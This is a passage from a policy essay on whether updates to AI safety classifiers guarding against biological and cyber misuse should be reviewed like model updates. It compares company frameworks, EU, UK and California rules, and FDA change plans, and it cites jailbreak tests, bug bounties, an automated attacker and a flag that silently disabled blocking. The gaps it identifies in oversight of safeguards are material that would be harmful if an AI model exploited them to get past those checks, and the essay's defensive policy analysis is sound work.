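| June 9, Fable 5 launch | Bounties, AISI's interim findings, other outside tests and an automated attack, all on cyber | Does not apply | Public bounty on Fable 5 itself: not done by launch. Jailbreak tests of the biology classifiers: not published. |
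| June 11, AI-development safeguard | Description of the new fallback | All cyber and biology results | Tests of the revised safeguard: not published. |
| July 1, cyber classifier | Over 99% of uses of one technique blocked | Biology results. Cyber red-teaming too, if the new classifier only added blocks. | CAISI's tests: done, details not published. Replay of the launch attacks: not published. |
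| August 7, biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | All cyber results | Check on harmful content: done, miss rate not published. Outside tests: not published. |
| September 1, Fable 5.1 | Cyber coverage, a repeated automated attack and three outside tests | The argument for Opus 4.8 as the cyber fallback | Final AISI results on Fable 5 and jailbreak tests of the biology classifier: not published. |
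| November, Fable 5.2 and the pause | Amodei's statement that the classifiers fell short for more capable models | September results only with supporting tests on the new model | Assessment behind the pause: done, but the quoted statement gives no results. |

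## What policies and laws require after a classifier update

A new model usually has to pass a safety review before release, but a developer can usually replace the classifier around that model without one. Company frameworks and laws set their firmest deadlines for models. Several also cover classifier changes that materially weaken protection, but the developer normally decides whether a change has done so.

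### Anthropic's commitments

In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic promised a review before it deployed a novel model, put an existing model on a new product surface, or offered a new form of access such as fine-tuning. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of its safety policy, would do the review. For other changes, including lasting changes to the safeguards themselves, it promised to monitor and respond. If it learned of a meaningful change that could materially affect its safety argument, the officer would investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. Anthropic would also re-assess the whole argument at least once a year. A retrained classifier could therefore go live first and be investigated later, if someone judged the change meaningful.

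This arrangement, including its 30-day deadline, depended on Anthropic noticing changes. The company planned to keep an inventory of its deployed models and check that the classifiers could still run on every product surface. Yet from that month until April 2026, the biology classifiers did not run on contractors' traffic. The Next Web reports that a flag meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk, and the company later raised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

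Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, doesn't repeat the 30-day promise. It requires a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover noteworthy changes to the safeguards and their effect on overall risk. Between reports, weakening the classifier around an existing model doesn't require an extra analysis. Anthropic must produce one only when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or when it finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds, in which case it has 30 days.

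A classifier change could go up to about seven months without a published assessment. Each report covers the period up to a date no more than 30 days before publication, so a change made just after that date may not be assessed until the next report. For example, the August 2026 report didn't have to include the biology revision of August 7, and the next report isn't due until mid-February 2027, six months after that change.

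Anthropic's policy limits how far the classifiers may weaken. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", but the policy includes no test for this. Suppose the first classifiers missed 5% of attacks in a fixed test and the current ones miss 1%. An update that raised the rate to 4% would quadruple the misses and still meet that standard. Anthropic also promises to "maintain equally or more robust measures over time", which seems to rule out such a loss, but it doesn't specify which earlier version is the baseline. Anthropic says in its Frontier Safety Roadmap that it can't assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

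Cyber classifiers are largely outside these rules because the policy's list of dangerous abilities includes chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but not cyberattacks. Anthropic still published more tests for its 2026 changes to Fable's cyber classifiers than for the biology revision, so the rules don't reliably predict which changes come with evidence.

Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company's mission. Outside review is mandatory only if the report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automating AI research and omits information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can also request a review, but it didn't request one for the August report, as the commentator Zvi (2026) notes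 in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed one section in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the report itself, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. They covered misalignment, so their review offers no outside check on the classifiers. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, concludes that Risk Reports increase transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

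Anthropic has made a separate commitment that comes closer to a review of classifier updates. After the dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026, it promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse and to share the safeguards it builds in response, so the government can test them independently. It set no deadline for sharing the safeguards and didn't promise that testing would come before release or that anyone would publish the results.

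This commitment applies only after a jailbreak. Anthropic hasn't promised to share a classifier it retrains because users complain about false positives, although that kind of update is more likely to let dangerous requests through. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to certain highly capable models and their safeguards before release, but that promise doesn't cover updates to an existing model's classifiers.

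### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's main safety policy is its Preparedness Framework. The April 2025 version covers new frontier models. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as allowing fine-tuning or releasing the weights, if the change means the earlier report on its safeguards no longer reasonably applies. Removing a classifier would seem to meet this test, and greatly loosening one might. Routine retraining probably wouldn't, unless OpenAI had reason to think the old evidence no longer held.

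An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards report and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the remaining risk is low enough. OpenAI promises to publish its findings with each frontier model release, so this promise doesn't require it to publish after a classifier update between releases. OpenAI (2026) said in May 2026 that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published the same day, applies parts of the Preparedness Framework to legal requirements in California and the EU, and includes sections on model reporting and on changes to the framework itself.

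Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, if a model reaches a level of ability that could enable severe misuse, an internal governance body must accept a safety case for it before general release. After release, Google can revise the safety case and the safeguards in response to red-teaming and new threat models. A classifier change could lead to a revision, but the framework sets no fixed deadline for one and doesn't commit Google to publishing it.

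The OpenAI and Google rules have the same practical problem as Anthropic's 30-day promise. Someone has to test a new classifier to decide whether it has undermined the old safety argument. If the developer tests only the changes it already considers significant, a harmful change that looks minor will go untested and unreviewed.

### UK guidance, EU rules and California law

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives voluntary guidance in five steps. The developer states what the safeguards must achieve, describes them, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular re-assessment, and decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The guidance includes "maintenance safeguards", which keep the other safeguards effective over time. It recommends having outsiders gather some of the evidence or check it, and publishing the justification, with redactions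 if necessary.

This process can easily cover a classifier update, because the guidance is about evaluating safeguards rather than models. But the developer chooses the schedule, so it could re-assess every six months and still follow the guidance, even if it deployed dozens of new versions between assessments.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most capable models and lists filtering of inputs and outputs as an example of a safeguard. Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed the code sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report, which must justify why the remaining risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. It would clearly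 have to do so if an updated classifier let through many more dangerous requests, but not after a small retraining that passes its regression tests.

If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an updated report, it must finish the risk assessment and the report before release. In other cases it must finish them within a reasonable time. Read literally, the code doesn't count a separate classifier as part of the model, so a company could argue that it may release a weaker classifier first and update the report later. That would be strange, because the code expects companies to assess a model together with the system around it. For its most capable models, a company must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions. The AI Office receives the full report, but the public gets a summary only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the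 risks.

The AI Act uses the term "substantial modification" for a change to an AI system that the provider didn't plan for in the original conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alter the system's assessed purpose. A new classifier can count because the definition applies to the whole system. For example, the provider of a hiring assistant might replace a filter it had relied on to meet the accuracy and robustness requirements. Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider will need a new conformity assessment for such a change. But an ordinary chat assistant usually isn't a high-risk system under the Act, so this rule doesn't cover most of the classifiers that guard against weapons and cyberattacks.

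California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of one. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which excludes an ordinary classifier. It also requires each large developer to describe how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified, so whether a new classifier has that effect on the model it protects depends partly on the developer. Anthropic handles such legal duties separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and its Transparency Hub lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside that policy.

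If no criterion mentions safeguards, a classifier change alone probably wouldn't count. A faulty classifier also wouldn't be a reportable "critical safety incident" just because it let dangerous requests through, since the law's definition covers specific events such as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.

Another part of SB 53, which may matter more here, prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Even if a classifier update required no new report, a developer could violate this rule by continuing to cite old red-team results as proof of current protection when it knew the new classifiers were much weaker. Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

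| Rule | Trigger | Reviewer | Deadline | What becomes public | Does a classifier change alone count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 report | Meaningful change that could affect the safety argument | Responsible Scaling Officer | 30 days, plus a yearly re-assessment | No promise | Yes, if material |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.4 | Noteworthy change in safeguards | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Next Risk Report, every 3–6 months | Redacted Risk Report | Yes, but only in the next report |
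| Anthropic, June 2026 commitment | New safeguard after a significant jailbreak | US government | None | No promise | Yes, if it responds to a jailbreak |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Deployment change that makes the safeguards report inapplicable | Safety Advisory Group, then leadership | Before deployment | Findings with each frontier model | Possibly, if major |
| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | New red-team results or threat models | Internal governance body | No fixed deadline after release | No promise | Possibly |
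| AI Security Institute principles | Developer's own schedule | Developer, with outside review | Developer chooses | Redacted justification, as a recommendation | Yes, at the next assessment |
| EU code of practice | Justification for accepting the risk materially undermined | Developer, which reports to the AI Office | Before release for model changes, otherwise a reasonable time | Summary, where necessary | Yes, if it materially weakens protection |
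| AI Act, substantial modification | Unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Provider or an independent body, depending on the system | Before the changed system goes on the market | Entry in an EU database for many systems | Yes, but only in high-risk systems |
| SB 53 | New or substantially modified frontier model | Developer | Before or at deployment | Transparency report | Probably not, unless the developer's criteria include it |

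### Approving a range of updates in advance

Medical regulators have dealt with a similar problem, because makers of AI-based medical devices want to retrain their software after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally requires a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since late 2022, the law has let manufacturers avoid some of these submissions by using a predetermined change control plan.

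Suppose a company sells software that detects strokes on brain scans and expects to retrain it for new scanners. With its original application to the FDA, the company submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will collect data, retrain the software, and test and release each version, and what results each version must achieve. The company also assesses the risks of these changes and explains how it will control them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can release new versions without further authorisation, but only if they follow the plan and pass its tests. A change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules, and the company generally needs FDA approval to alter the plan itself.

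A plan for a safety classifier could allow retraining on newly reported jailbreaks if the constitution and design stay the same. It would set the largest acceptable drop in performance from the last version that outsiders had red-teamed, both overall and for each kind of harm. The cyber patch of July 2026 might have qualified. The biology revision in August would have needed separate approval because Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution. Such a plan would address a major complaint about reviewing every update, since the reviewer would examine the testing procedure once instead of each version.

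The most serious problem with the comparison is that attackers adapt to a classifier, while stroke patients don't study the software and alter their scans to fool it. A good sample of past scans can therefore show how a new version of the stroke software will perform on future ones, but a plan for a classifier would have to include fresh attempts to break each version.

The FDA expects a manufacturer to specify its planned changes, but a classifier's developer can't know what the next jailbreak will look like. Its plan could define how it will develop and test a fix, but not what the fix will be. Publishing the details is also riskier for a classifier, because a list of tests and pass marks would help attackers look for what the tests leave out.

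The FDA can refuse to authorise a change plan, and selling a device outside the rules is illegal. No equivalent body approves plans for the classifiers around general-purpose models. The EU's AI Office receives reports on these models but doesn't approve each one before release, and Anthropic's June 2026 commitment to US government testing is voluntary. If a company wrote and approved its own change plan, its procedures would be clearer, but outsiders would have little more reason to trust them. The AI Act is closer to the FDA's system in how it treats high-risk systems that keep learning. Changes to these systems don't count as substantial modifications if the provider planned and documented them in the original assessment.

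### The case for equal treatment

The main argument for treating classifier updates like model updates is that both can change how much dangerous help a person gets. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its safeguards and how developers test them. In the example safety case by Clymer and colleagues, halving the time needed to get past the safeguards could double the expected harm without any change to the model. It would be hard to justify requiring a review when a new model causes that increase but not when a new classifier does.

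Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused general releases of advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up. If weak classifiers are a reason not to release a stronger model, weakening the classifiers on an existing model deserves similar attention.

A defender of the current rules could point out that a new model may have abilities nobody has measured, whereas a classifier can only block or allow what the existing model can already do. This is a good reason to repeat tests of dangerous abilities for a new model and skip them for a new classifier. It doesn't justify skipping tests of the safeguards, because the model's existing abilities may be dangerous enough if the new classifier fails to block them.

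Unequal rules also create a bad incentive. A developer can launch a model with very strict classifiers, pass the review, and relax them later when nobody has to review the change. This needn't involve bad faith. Anthropic, for example, openly planned to narrow Fable 5's biology classifiers after launch. But users complain about false positives every day, while people who succeed in misusing a model usually keep quiet. Over many updates, the complaints will tend to push a classifier towards blocking less, and a review at launch can't correct for that.

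### The case against, and the replies

The most convincing objection is urgency, since a jailbreak that is already spreading can't wait for weeks of review. Under its draft framework for scoring jailbreaks, Anthropic would begin deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the highest severity. Urgency justifies a later deadline for emergency patches, but not a permanent exemption. The objection also doesn't apply to updates that reduce false positives. Those updates can matter a great deal to researchers whose work is blocked, but delaying them for a few more days of testing won't leave a known jailbreak open.

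Another objection is that classifiers change too often. If Anthropic updated its probe-based system weekly, repeating the system's 1,736 hours of red-teaming after each update would take about 90,000 hours a year, equivalent to 45 full-time workers. In non-binding plans from October 2024, Anthropic already expected to update its classifiers regularly with data from monitoring, bug bounties and red-teaming.

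Automated red-teaming weakens this objection considerably. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that it had built an automated attacker and compared it with the bug bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. The test used the same eight questions against three generations of production classifiers. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 combinations and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

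At that speed, a developer could attack every weekly version before release. It could also run the same attacker for the same time against the old and new classifiers, a much fairer comparison than two bounties with different participants. A developer that retrains every day would still have to group its updates or finish some tests after release. Anthropic's summary doesn't show whether the newer classifiers resisted better than the older ones, and one company's program may keep missing the same weaknesses. Zvi concluded from the August risk report that the UK institute was much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other methods. That report predates the October result, but it is a good reason to keep using outside testers.

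The published record for Fable doesn't support exempting classifier updates on the grounds that they usually tighten protection. Of the three changes to its cyber and biology classifiers that Anthropic announced between July and September 2026, only July's was meant to block more, while the other two reduced the number of interventions. Three is a small sample, and the routine patches that companies don't announce may be mostly additions. But retraining meant to close one gap can open others, so the developer's intention isn't enough to exempt an update.

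Reviews could also discourage patches. If each update requires two weeks of review work, a developer may wait until it has ten fixes to release together, which delays the first nine. Requiring just a quick regression test for changes that can only add blocks would avoid much of this delay.

Attackers could also use published results for each version to learn when a weaker classifier is in use. Developers can instead send those results privately to a government tester or an independent evaluator, and publish only the date of the change, the kind of testing and whether the version passed. Readers would then know that old evidence might no longer apply, without learning where to attack.

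On balance, a classifier update that could let more dangerous requests through should meet the same standard of evidence as a model update, although the tests can be narrower and, in an emergency, finish later. The tiered rule for repeating red-teaming is one way to decide how much testing to do. Existing policies would need only modest changes. Anthropic could extend its extra analyses between Risk Reports to cover safeguards that become significantly weaker, and developers subject to SB 53 could include such changes in their own criteria for a "substantially modified" model. The EU could clarify that the code's pre-release deadline applies to deliberate changes to classifiers as well as to the model.
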